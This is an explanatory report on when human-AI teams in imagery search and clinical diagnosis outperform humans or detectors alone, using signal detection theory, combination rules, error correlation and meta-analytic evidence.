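# When human-AI teams outperform either alone in detection and analyst tasks

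## What it means for a team to outperform a human or a machine alone

Imagery analysts search satellite and aerial pictures for objects such as missile launchers, vehicles and ships, and most of the pictures contain none. Detection software can search the same pictures and draw a box around anything that resembles its target, leaving the analyst to decide what is in the box. The US military's Project Maven, which started in 2017, used this kind of software on drone video arriving faster than people could watch it. Airport screeners, radiologists and face examiners work with comparable software.

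Pierson (2026) reports in *Sensing the Threat* that, as of January 2026, US analysts still scanned much of their imagery by hand, and their agencies treated automation as advice even where it outperformed people working without it. Pierson, who used to direct analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, argues for much wider adoption, so this is an advocate's account. It leaves open whether an analyst working with a detector does better than the analyst alone, the detector alone, or both.

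A team shows *augmentation* when it does better than the human alone, whether or not it beats the machine alone. It shows *complementarity* when it does better than the human alone and also better than the machine alone. Some researchers, among them Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call this synergy. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition as an inequality:

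L(team) < min{ L(human), L(machine) }

Here L is the error that each makes on a set of cases with known answers.

A researcher who doesn't test the machine alone can easily find augmentation and miss the lack of complementarity. Suppose an analyst working alone judges 70 of 100 images correctly, the detector alone judges 85 correctly, and the analyst with the detector's boxes on the screen judges 80 correctly. A researcher who tests only the analyst, with and without the boxes, will correctly report a gain of ten images, but won't know that the detector alone would have got five more right than the analyst using the boxes.

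In experiments, some human-AI teams outperform only the human, while others outperform both the human and the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same screen layout, participant pool and AI accuracy for different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. People classifying birds with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone.

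| Task | Human alone | Machine alone | Team | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented imagery search | 70% | 85% | 80% | Augmentation only |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Augmentation only |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | Complementarity |

On average, the teams in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled beat the humans but not the better of human and machine.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sorts cases into eight patterns to show where a team gains or loses, based on whether the human's own judgment, the machine's judgment and the final decision were each right or wrong. The invented team might have corrected five of the detector's 15 errors and wrongly overruled ten of its 85 correct answers. A team beats its machine only if its corrections outnumber its wrong overrulings. Corrections will be scarce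 if human and machine tend to go wrong on the same cases, a tendency measured by *error correlation*.

### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

Counting correct judgments is a rough way to score a search, because it doesn't distinguish missing a target from reporting one that is not there. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, measures the two errors separately. The *hit rate* is the share of targets that a judge reports, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of non-targets that the judge reports as targets.

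Skill is only part of what moves these two rates. Heeger, in *Signal Detection Theory*, imagines doctors with equally good training who look at the same scan for a tumour. One fears missing an early cancer and says yes on slight evidence. Another worries about needless surgery and holds out for strong evidence. They have the same information, but the first will score more hits and more false alarms. The theory therefore separates *sensitivity*, meaning how well a judge tells targets from non-targets, from the *decision criterion*, the amount of evidence the judge requires before reporting a target. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

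d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes roughly 1 and 16% becomes roughly −1. A judge who cannot tell targets from non-targets has a d′ of 0. The criterion, c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], is negative for a judge who tends to answer yes.

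Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through the example of a judge with a hit rate of 93.32% and a false alarm rate of 30.85%. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2 and c is −0.5. A stricter judge with a hit rate of 69.15% and a false alarm rate of 6.68% would also have a d′ of 2, but a c of +0.5. If half the images contain a target, both judges are right about 81% of the time. If only one image in a thousand contains a target, the lenient judge is right on 69% of images and the strict one on 93%, even though they are equally good at telling targets from non-targets.

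A detector's box may shift an analyst's criterion without changing their sensitivity. An analyst who starts saying yes to every box may find more targets, which will look like an improvement in a study that reports only the hit rate. Using d′ does not fully solve this problem, because it assumes that the evidence from targets and from non-targets follows two bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov think equal widths are especially doubtful for some tasks, and where the assumption fails, d′ changes with the criterion.

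### When targets are rare

*Prevalence* is the share of cases that contain a target, and in many searches it is tiny. If 100 of 100,000 images contain a launcher, a detector with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% will find 90 of those 100 and raise false alarms on 4,995 of the other 99,900. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or less than 2%, are real, even though its d′ of about 2.9 is good.

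The alarms still carry a lot of information. An alarm raises the chance that an image contains a launcher from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 57, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 1 in 9,500. But the analyst sees dozens of false alarms for every real one. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015) makes the same calculation for an imaginary air cargo screener with the same two rates and a prevalence of 1%, and finds that 15% of alarms are real. Cazares argues that developers look at the share of threats that set off the alarm and are pleased with 90%, while operators look at the share of alarms that turn out to be threats and may ignore the system or switch it off after enough false ones.

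A stricter threshold makes a larger share of alarms real, but it also misses more targets. If the detector in the launcher example gave a false alarm on only one non-target in 1,000, about 30% of its alarms would be real. With d′ unchanged, though, it would find only about 43 of the 100 launchers.

People also become more likely to miss a target as targets become scarcer, which Speed, Wheeler and colleagues describe as the prevalence effect in *Characterizing Human Performance*. Searchers seem to shift their criterion because they learn that the answer is nearly always no. A laboratory test with targets in half the images is therefore a poor guide to the field. Participants are readier to say yes than working analysts would be, and the aid looks far more trustworthy because 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real at that prevalence.

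### Three ways to arrange a team

Usually the machine advises and the human decides, as in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. A machine in this role is called a *decision aid*, and the mark, box, alarm or score that shows its result is called a *cue*. Military software that marks possible targets for a person to judge is called *aided target recognition*. Because the analyst still looks at every image, they can in principle find the ten launchers that the detector missed and reject the 4,995 false alarms.

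Whether a team outperforms both the human and the machine alone depends on how the analyst treats the machine's cues. *Compliance* means acting on an aid's alarm, and *reliance* means accepting its silence as a sign that no target is present. An analyst can do too much or too little of either. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) distinguishes *misuse*, acting on the aid's judgments uncritically, from *disuse*, giving them too little weight. *Automation bias* is a form of misuse in which people use the machine's output instead of examining the evidence themselves.

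Alternatively, the machine filters first and the human sees only what it flags. The analyst then reviews 5,085 images instead of 100,000, but never sees the ten launchers the machine missed. Cazares puts a second, better screening system behind the cargo screener, and the arithmetic would be the same if a person did the second check. The first stage passes on 90 of 100 threats along with 500 false alarms. The second stage recognises 88 of the 90 threats and wrongly confirms 25 of the 500 false alarms. Now 78% of final alarms are real, but the overall hit rate falls from 90% to 88%. No second stage could raise it above 90%, because the first stage has already missed ten threats.

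Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, ran a search of this kind on real satellite imagery of about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. Their detector had a hit rate of 94.5% and a false alarm rate of 1.6% in validation. It still produced about 9,300 detections across nearly 20 million overlapping image squares, and a clustering step merged these into 2,079 candidate locations. The area contained 16 real sites. Six people reviewed the candidates, and all six missed the same site. The detector had flagged it with near-total confidence, but the clustering step discarded isolated detections, so the reviewers never saw it.

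*Deferral* uses a rule to send some cases to the machine and others to the human. Campagner and colleagues stress that only one of the two then produces the final judgment, so neither corrects the other. The team can still show complementarity. Suppose a detector is right on 95% of desert images and 60% of harbour images, while an analyst is right on 80% of each. On an even mixture, the detector alone scores 77.5% and the analyst alone 80%, but the team scores 87.5% if the detector takes the desert images and the analyst takes the harbours. Finding a rule that sends each case to the better judge may be the hard part. Few experiments have tried deferral. Of the more than 100 that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, only three assigned separate parts of the task to human and machine in advance.

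### The three-arm comparison

A test of complementarity must compare the human alone, the machine alone and the team on the same cases with the same scoring. Many studies leave out the machine alone, so Vaccaro and colleagues had to exclude them. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a recent example from outside detection, includes all three. People, a language model, and people advised by the model managed stock under identical customer demand. The team averaged 0.534, against 0.484 for the better of the other two. Even here, neither the people nor the model worked entirely alone, since both started from the recommendations of a conventional ordering algorithm.

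The machine has to produce its judgments anyway, but a fair machine-alone arm also needs a threshold suited to working alone, or a comparison of sensitivity. Engineers may set an aid to raise many alarms because they expect a person to weed them out, and it will perform badly at that setting if researchers treat its alarms as final. Marcum and colleagues give no machine-alone score for their search. Counting all 2,079 candidates as reports would make more than 99% of them wrong, but nobody would choose that threshold for a detector without a reviewer.

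The people who work with the machine also need to be comparable to those who work without it. In the missile-site search, however, three people with moderate experience of imagery searched unaided, while the four whose aided results provide the main comparison were novices.

A team's advantage can disappear as AI improves. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models an AI that may first become good enough to help the human and later good enough to replace the human. The team can outperform both only between those two points. A team that beat its detector in 2017 might do worse than a detector from 2026.

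An agency can have good reasons to keep a team that doesn't outperform both the human and the machine alone, and the most obvious is speed. In the Chinese study, experienced searchers working unaided took about 60 hours on average, while novices aided by the detector took about 42 minutes, plus about 13 hours of computer processing. Both groups scored about 90% on F1, a measure that combines the share of sites found with the share of reports that were correct. Reducing workload can matter as much as speed when analysts have more imagery than they can open. As Ferrario and colleagues point out, complementarity doesn't measure these benefits. A team can also achieve it when both members are poor judges and the team is only slightly better, or when constant monitoring wears out the human.

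Accountability is a different sort of reason to keep a human involved. Pierson notes that US intelligence analysts are personally responsible for judgments that may influence military action. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. They add that a human may be worth keeping to catch rare but very serious errors, even if the machine is more accurate on average. That holds only if the human does catch those errors, so a study would have to count them separately. Where the rules require a human decision, the agency can still use the machine-alone score to see how much accuracy it loses by following them, which in the invented search was five images in every hundred.

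## What theory says a team can gain from two imperfect judges

An analyst and a detector that examine the same image each have some evidence about whether it contains a target, and each is sometimes wrong. Signal detection theory predicts how well they could perform together, based on how well each performs alone and how their judgments are combined. These predictions help show whether a team did poorly because its members had little evidence to add to each other's or because it combined their judgments badly.

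Suppose an analyst has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5 and a detector has one of 2.0. Half the images contain a target, and neither judge leans towards yes or no. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the detector is equally likely to get an image wrong whether or not the analyst does. Alone, the analyst will be right on 77.3% of images and the detector on 84.1%.

The detector and the analyst will both be right on 65.1% of images and both wrong on 3.6%. They will disagree on the other 31.3%, where the detector is right 61% of the time and the analyst 39%. If the team keeps every answer its members agree on, its score depends entirely on how it settles the disagreements.

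### Five ways to combine two judgments

In signal detection theory, each judge's evidence is a number that tends to be higher for targets. For non-targets it varies around 0, for targets it varies around the judge's d′, and in both cases its standard deviation is 1. A team can multiply the analyst's number by a weight a and the detector's by a weight b, add the results, and say yes if the total is high enough. Writing h for the analyst's d′ and m for the detector's, the team's sensitivity is

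d′(team) = (a × h + b × m) / √(a² + b²)

The numerator is the difference between the average totals for targets and non-targets, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the total. Independent errors partly cancel, so adding a second judge can help.

*Optimal weighting* sets each weight in proportion to the judge's sensitivity. Putting a = h and b = m into the formula gives

d′(optimal) = √(h² + m²)

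For the pair in the worked example, this is √(2.25 + 4) = 2.5, and no other rule does better under these assumptions. The team is right on 89.4% of images, five percentage points above the detector alone, even though the analyst is clearly the weaker judge.

A team that doesn't know which judge is better can use *uniform weighting*, which gives both the same weight. Its d′ is (h + m)/√2, or 2.47 here, so ignoring a moderate difference in skill barely lowers d′. If the team knows which judge is better, it might instead follow that judge every time, a rule called *best decides*. Its d′ is then the larger of h and m, in this case 2.0. The team can't show complementarity under this rule, because its answers are the detector's answers.

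These rules for weighting evidence need the detector to share a graded score. Many detectors only say yes or no, and for them the usual model is the *contingent criterion*, which Bartlett and McCarley trace to work by Robinson and Sorkin in 1985. The analyst becomes readier to say yes after the detector has said yes, and less ready after it has said no. The team's hit rate is then

H(team) = H(detector) × H(analyst after yes) + [1 − H(detector)] × H(analyst after no)

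where H stands for a hit rate. The false alarm rate has the same form, with false alarm rates in place of hit rates.

The analyst should shift their criterion by as much as the detector's answer changes the odds. In the example, a yes from the detector makes a target 5.3 times as likely as a non-target, so the analyst should agree unless their own evidence favours a non-target by more than 5.3 to 1. An analyst who does this will report 96.9% of targets and 64.1% of non-targets after a yes. After a no, they will report 35.9% of targets and 3.1% of non-targets. The team's overall hit rate is 87.2%, its false alarm rate is 12.8% and its d′ is about 2.27. The team loses almost half the possible gain over the detector because the detector gives the analyst only a yes or no instead of its score.

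The least efficient of the five is the *coin flip*, in which the team picks one of the two answers at random whenever they differ. Its hit rate (80.7%) and false alarm rate (19.3%) are the averages of its members' rates, and its d′ is about 1.74.

| Rule | d′ | Images judged correctly | Disagreements settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 2.50 | 89.4% | 78% |
| Uniform weighting | 2.47 | 89.2% | 77% |
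| Contingent criterion | 2.27 | 87.2% | 71% |
| Best decides (detector alone) | 2.00 | 84.1% | 61% |
| Coin flip | 1.74 | 80.7% | 50% |
| Analyst alone | 1.50 | 77.3% | 39% |

The coin-flip team scores more than three points above the analyst and about as far below the detector, so it shows augmentation without complementarity. This matters because volunteers in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments came closest to the least efficient rules.

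Voting doesn't solve the problem. *Information-sharing and aggregation models for interacting minds* (Migdał, Rączaszek-Leonardi and colleagues, 2011) extends several of these models to larger groups and shows that a vote between two judges is equivalent to a coin flip, since a split vote has no majority. Voting starts to help with three judges, such as two analysts and a detector.

A team can also settle every disagreement the same way. If it reports a target whenever either member does, the pair in the worked example has a hit rate of 96.4% and a false alarm rate of 34.9%. If it requires both to say yes, the rates are 65.1% and 3.6%. Under either rule d′ is about 2.19, which is higher than the detector's. But when half the images contain targets, the team is right on only 80.7% of them, the same as if it settled disagreements by coin flip. Requiring both to say yes is more accurate when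 targets are scarce. With a target in one image in ten, that team would be right on 93.3% of images, but most of the improvement comes from being strict. The detector alone would reach 93.0% with a threshold suited to that prevalence.

### When one judge is much better than the other

Uniform weighting comes from research on pairs of people. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed two people a pair of brief displays, one of which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person chose a display privately, and they discussed their choices if they disagreed. The researchers proposed that people can tell each other how confident they feel about a choice, but not how reliable that confidence is. A poor judge who feels nearly certain then counts for as much as an equally confident good judge.

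Under that rule, a weak partner can make the team worse than its better member alone. The team beats its better member only if (h + m)/√2 exceeds m, which requires h/m to exceed √2 − 1, or about 0.41. In the worked example the ratio is 0.75, so the team gains. With an analyst whose d′ was below 0.83, an equally weighted team would perform worse than the detector alone.

Bahrami and colleagues found what the rule predicts. Pairs whose members had similar sensitivity outperformed their better member. In another experiment, the researchers secretly added noise to one person's display, and most pairs did worse than their better member when the weaker one's sensitivity fell below about 40% of the stronger one's. When people could share their choices but not discuss them, pairs did no better than their better member. Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel (2021) found the same pattern in *Haptic communication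 optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, where partners couldn't talk but held linked handles and could feel how hard the other was pushing.

Software designers can tell users how reliable a detector is, but the ratio of the analyst's d′ to the detector's still matters for any team that has trouble judging relative skill. That ratio falls as detectors improve. If the detector's d′ rose to 4.0 while the analyst's stayed at 1.5, the ratio would be 0.375. Uniform weighting would then give the team a d′ of 3.89, slightly worse than the detector alone, while optimal weighting would still give 4.27. When errors are independent, adding a partner, however weak, never makes an optimally weighted team worse.

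### When both judges rely on the same evidence

Two judges looking at the same image probably won't make independent errors, because camouflage, haze or an odd camera angle can mislead both. Let ρ be the correlation between the analyst's evidence and the detector's, measured separately among targets and among non-targets. The standard deviation of the weighted total is then √(a² + b² + 2ρab). A positive ρ makes it larger, because shared errors add up instead of cancelling.

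The best weights become a = h − ρm for the analyst and b = m − ρh for the detector. Putting them into the formula for the team gives

d′(optimal) = √[(h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)]

When ρ = 0, this reduces to the earlier result. As ρ rises, the analyst's weight shrinks, reaching zero when ρ equals h/m, the ratio of the weaker sensitivity to the stronger (0.75 for the worked pair). At that correlation, d′ = m, so the team is exactly as good as the detector alone, because the analyst's evidence adds nothing useful to the detector's.

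| Correlation of evidence | Optimal weighting | Weighted as if independent | Uniform weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.21 |
| 0.40 | 2.14 | 2.13 | 2.09 |
| 0.50 | 2.08 | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| 0.75 | 2.00 | 1.91 | 1.87 |

A correlation of 0.25 halves the gain. Teams that don't adjust their weights for correlation lose their advantage over the detector at lower correlations than teams that do. A team that weights its members as if they were independent falls behind the detector at a correlation of about 0.59, and one that weights them equally falls behind at about 0.53.

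Above 0.75 the formula shows a gain again, but only because the analyst's weight turns negative. The team would be using the analyst's evidence to estimate whatever was misleading both judges and subtract it. An agency would be unlikely to run a search in which an analyst's suspicion counted against a target, so in practice the ratio is the limit.

Error correlation differs from the correlation between the two judges' evidence because it depends only on whether their answers were right or wrong. For the pair in the worked example, an evidence correlation of 0.75 would produce an error correlation of roughly 0.5.

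People may also overestimate the value of a second opinion through *correlation neglect*, which means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000, with a doctor and an AI that each flag 70% of cases and 1% of healthy people. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two independent flags mean 83.1%. The same arithmetic would apply to an analyst and a detector looking for a rare missile launcher. If both respond to the same suspicious shadow, the second flag adds very little, and an analyst who treats it as independent could put the chance of a launcher at 83% when it is closer to 6.5%.

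The framework measures overlap as the share of the AI's information that the human already has. At moderate overlap, a person who ignores the correlation between their judgment and the AI's does worse with a weak AI than alone, because they count the shared information twice. Only a much better AI makes up for this error. The model also implies that overlap stays about the same as an AI gets better at using the same information, though new sensors could change it. For imagery, this suggests that a detector using radar data the analyst never sees might be a better partner than a more accurate detector using the same photograph as the analyst.

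In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) estimated how correlated people and machines are in their underlying confidence. They collected 28,997 classifications from 145 people, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories such as bear, boat and oven. Five image-recognition networks classified the same photographs. The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

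By those figures, a machine that is less accurate than a person could help that person as much as a second person would. For a person with a d′ of 1.5, the correlated formula gives a team d′ of 1.63 with an equally skilled second person at a correlation of 0.7. A machine with a d′ of 1.2 would give about the same result at a correlation of 0.4. The 16-category task isn't a yes-or-no search, so this only illustrates the size of the effect. But Steyvers and colleagues found that adding a less accurate network to a person could help more than adding another person.

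Their teams had an advantage over real ones, however, because a statistical model combined the answers and no human had to decide how far to trust the machine. The model could also use confidence ratings from both sides. On the most distorted photographs, teams were right 74.8% of the time when the model used those ratings and corrected for each side's typical mistakes, and 63.6% when it did neither. The researchers also compared each mixed pair with pairs of people and pairs of networks, not with a single judge. Their finding that person and machine must be close in accuracy therefore addresses a slightly different question from whether a team outperforms either member alone.

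The networks in that experiment are now old, and newer results are less encouraging. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was about 20 percentage points more accurate than people on average, and people also found many of the questions it got wrong hard. The best combination reached 69.3% accuracy, only 0.4 points above the AI alone. This fits the theory, since a wide gap in skill lowers the correlation at which the gain disappears. Human and AI errors overlapped less on two of the tasks, so there is more room for teamwork on those tasks than the average suggests.

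### Counting overrides and switches

Researchers can't observe anyone's internal evidence, but they can record answers. Campagner and colleagues derive a condition for complementarity that needs nothing else. Suppose the human gives an answer, sees the machine's, and then makes a final decision, and suppose the team keeps every answer on which the two agree. When they disagree, the human can *override* the machine by keeping their own answer, or *switch* to the machine's. Then

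team's correct answers − machine's = right overrides − wrong overrides

team's correct answers − human's = right switches − wrong switches

The team beats both members exactly when both overrides and switches are right more often than wrong. In the worked example, a coin-flip team would make about six right overrides and nearly ten wrong ones per 100 images, so it does worse than the detector. Because the condition only counts right and wrong decisions, it holds however the evidence is distributed, but it can't be used to predict whether an analyst's overrides will be accurate.

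Campagner and colleagues apply it to seven clinical datasets, in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In one, 12 radiologists classified knee injuries from MRI scans with help from a simulated AI. In another, 21 endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions from video clips with help from a real AI.

| | Knee MRI | Colorectal video |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 0.76 | 0.77 |
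| AI alone | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Team | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Overrides, right and wrong | 202 and 238 | 954 and 251 |
| Switches, right and wrong | 46 and 21 | 827 and 540 |
| Disagreements settled correctly | 49% | 69% |
| Error correlation | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The radiologists gained slightly from the AI because most of their switches to its answer were right. But they overrode it far more often than they switched, and more than half of their overrides were wrong. They settled 49% of disagreements correctly, which is about chance, while following the AI every time would have settled 56% correctly. The endoscopists settled 69% correctly, against 58% if they had always kept their own answers, and their team outperformed both the endoscopists alone and the AI alone.

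The error correlations calculated from the published counts are surprising. The radiologists and their AI made almost unrelated mistakes, so they had more to gain from each other than the endoscopists and their AI did, but they still failed to realise that gain. To benefit from low error correlation, a team also has to recognise which member is right.

Neither set of doctors always followed the agreement rule. In the MRI study, doctors abandoned a correct answer they shared with the AI 11 times and a shared wrong answer once. The net loss of 10 correct answers is part of the 46 by which the team trailed the AI. In the colorectal study, doctors corrected 245 shared errors and changed 173 shared correct answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 72, perhaps because they were seeing the clip a second time. Campagner and colleagues' general condition covers these cases by adding the net gain or loss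 to both sums.

Three of the seven teams beat both members. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and wrong overrides outnumbered right ones. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts don't fit that explanation very well, because doctors in all four teams kept their own answer in at least two-thirds of disagreements. The doctors were willing to overrule the AI but did so in the wrong cases.

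### Why confidence can't guarantee a gain

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that following the more confident judge can fail to find the right cases, even when both judges report their confidence perfectly honestly. They consider *calibrated* judges, which means that of all the images a judge gives a 90% chance of containing a target, 90% do. A team rule turns the two judges' probabilities into a yes or no, and always gives the same answer for the same pair. They call a rule reliable if the team is never less accurate than its worse member, whatever the images are like.

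According to one theorem, any rule for combining two judges that never does worse than both of them must essentially follow the same judge all the time. Averaging their probabilities, voting, and following the more confident judge all do worse than both judges in some situations.

For example, suppose an analyst and a detector each search 15 images for targets. Nine images contain obvious targets, and both judges give these a 90% chance of containing one. Four are obscure, two with targets and two without, and both judges give these 40%. The last two are decoys with no target. The analyst gives the first decoy 90% and the detector gives it 40%, while the ratings for the second are reversed. Both judges are calibrated, because nine of the ten images that each rates at 90% contain targets, as do two of the five that each rates at 40%.

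Each judge alone misses two obscure targets and falls for one decoy, so each is right on 12 of the 15. A team that follows the more confident judge, or averages the two judges' probabilities, falls for both decoys and is right on only 11. In every disagreement, the more confident judge is the one who was fooled, and neither judge could know this from their own record.

The team could have learned from records of earlier disagreements that the images in dispute always turned out to be decoys. Answering no to both of the current ones would make it right on 13 images, more than either member alone. Peng and colleagues consider this kind of learning the most promising way forward for human-AI teams. It requires cases with known answers that both members judged on their own, and the lessons could become outdated when the agency installs a new detector or searches a different region.

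The theorem also doesn't apply when the judges are independent, which is why optimal weighting was safe in the worked example, but Peng and colleagues point out that nobody can ensure independence between a person and an algorithm. Another exception is that the team can safely follow a calibrated judge who gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. So the detector could decide by default, with the analyst overruling it only when certain, for instance because a photograph from the ground shows that the supposed launcher is a crane. A probability of 95% isn't enough, and the exception doesn't cover an analyst who feels certain but is occasionally wrong, because that analyst isn't calibrated.

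The theorem rules out a guaranteed gain, but many teams still do gain. Campagner and colleagues therefore overstate it when they cite it as showing that complementarity is generally impossible for such rules. The theorem is consistent with the findings of *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, in which even recalibrated AI confidence couldn't reliably identify the questions on which people would do better.

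### Two claims that complementarity is impossible

Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that no team can achieve complementarity by choosing between its members' answers if the benchmark is whichever member did better on each individual case. This benchmark is much stricter than the usual one. For the worked pair it would score 96.4%, failing only where both members are wrong, and a team that picks between their two answers can at best match that score. By the usual definition, the optimally weighted team shows complementarity at 89.4%.

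Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use the ordinary definition and claim to have found the exact error correlation above which no rule based on answers and confidence can help. A formula like that would be valuable, since an agency could measure the correlation before buying a system. For two judges with the same accuracy A, their closed-form threshold reduces to

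ρ* = A² / (1 − A)

At 80% accuracy, the formula gives 0.64/0.2, or 3.2. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the formula rules out nothing at any accuracy above about 62%. For the worked pair, the version for unequal judges gives about 2.6, which is also above 1.

Guo and colleagues say in a footnote that the formula is exact only near chance, where they simplify the threshold to A. But they apply this simplified threshold to judges who are right 80% of the time, and say the pair needs an error correlation below 0.8. They also say that nearly perfect judges need a correlation near zero, although a threshold equal to A would rise towards 1 as accuracy improved.

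Even near chance, the correlation threshold of 0.5 conflicts with the standard model. For two equally good judges, the correlated formula simplifies to d′ × √(2/(1 + ρ)). This is larger than d′ for any correlation below 1, though the possible gain shrinks as the correlation rises.

Their formula for the best possible team has a similar problem. For the example pair with independent errors, it predicts 97.7% accuracy, while optimal weighting gives 89.4%. The rule that is supposed to reach 97.7% picks one judge's answer on each image, and no such rule can exceed 96.4%, because both judges are wrong on the other 3.6% of images.

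Guo and colleagues also tested their threshold on the photographs from Steyvers and colleagues' experiment and on a second set of images. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average over their better member, and pairs at or above it gained 0.3, which was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that teams gain less when their members make the same mistakes, as the standard model predicts. To find out whether its own analysts and detector can help each other, an agency would do better to have both judge the same images with known answers and count how often only one is right.

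## What pooled results from many experiments show

An agency that hasn't run its own test can draw on other people's. A *meta-analysis* averages the results of many experiments and checks whether they vary with the task, the people or the machine. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues is the most useful for this question because it covers only three-arm experiments. The researchers searched three databases for papers from January 2020 to June 2023, and 74 of the 5,126 they found qualified. These papers describe 106 experiments, many of which tried several versions of an aid or scored performance in several ways, which produced 370 comparisons.

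They expressed each comparison as *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation among participants, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In the invented imagery search, the team scored ten points above the analysts and five below the detector. If individual scores had a standard deviation of ten points, the team's g would be 1.0 against the analysts and −0.5 against the detector. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers average results for accuracy with results for completion time. But the same five-point shortfall would give a g of −1.0 if the standard deviation were five points, so a large g isn't always a large difference in practice.

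On average, human-AI teams showed augmentation without complementarity. They performed better than humans alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever member did better alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). The negative estimate seems robust, since it stays between −0.28 and −0.19 when any single paper is left out. The positive estimate may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that experiments in which AI helped people were more likely to be published.

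Complementarity was not rare, even though the average was negative. Researchers scored people's decisions on accuracy in 315 of the comparisons, and the team beat its better member in 140 of these, or 44%.

### Which member is stronger

The best predictor of whether a team outperformed both its members was which member did better alone. In the 121 comparisons where the human was better, teams outperformed the human alone (g = 0.46). In the other 249, where the AI was better, teams did much worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

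| Comparisons | Team against better member | Team against human | Team against AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Human better alone | 0.46 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | 0.74 | −0.53 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.07 |
| Deep learning | −0.02 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Simpler models | −0.59 | 0.58 | −0.32 |

In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone explains that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. That is plausible, but the pooled data don't test it. The data do show that people performed better with a weaker AI than alone, so a team's performance doesn't always fall between that of its members.

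Part of the contrast arises because the team is compared with its better member. When that is the human, augmentation is enough, but when it is the AI, the team has to outperform the AI as well. People gained from the AI in both cases, and gained more when the AI was the better member (0.74 against 0.40). An agency that replaced its detector with a much better one might therefore lose complementarity and still get more accurate answers from its analysts.

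Vaccaro and colleagues separate *decision tasks*, in which people choose from a set of options or give a number, from *creation tasks*, in which they produce open-ended work such as text or an image. Imagery search is a decision task, and about nine in ten of the comparisons involved tasks of this kind. Teams performed worse than the better of the human or AI alone on decision tasks (g = −0.27) and better on creation tasks (g = 0.19). The difference between the two effects is statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks, based on only 34 comparisons, is not significant by itself.

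The researchers suggest that creation suits teams because people can supply the ideas and leave routine filling-in to the AI. The relative skill of people and AI could also explain much of the difference. Teams beat people by similar amounts on both kinds of task, but they beat the AI by far more on creation, which suggests that the AI of the time was worse at creation. The gap between deep learning and simpler models follows the same pattern.

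Human-AI teams appeared to improve over time. Their average result against the better of the human or the AI alone rose from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to 0.01 in papers from 2022. Their lead over people alone stayed near 0.6, while their result against the AI alone rose from −0.21 to 0.82. The later experiments seem to have used AI that was weaker relative to their participants, so the improvement is poor evidence that researchers had learned to build better teams.

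### One interface on reviews, birds and satellite images

The experiment with hotel reviews and bird pictures had a third task, the closest of the three to an imagery analyst's work. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) asked people to sort satellite images into ten kinds of scene, such as glacier, cloud, meadow and golf course. They recruited 225 online workers, 25 for each combination of task and condition, and gave each person 30 items. One group worked without AI, another saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers along with warnings about the kinds of item on which the AI often failed.

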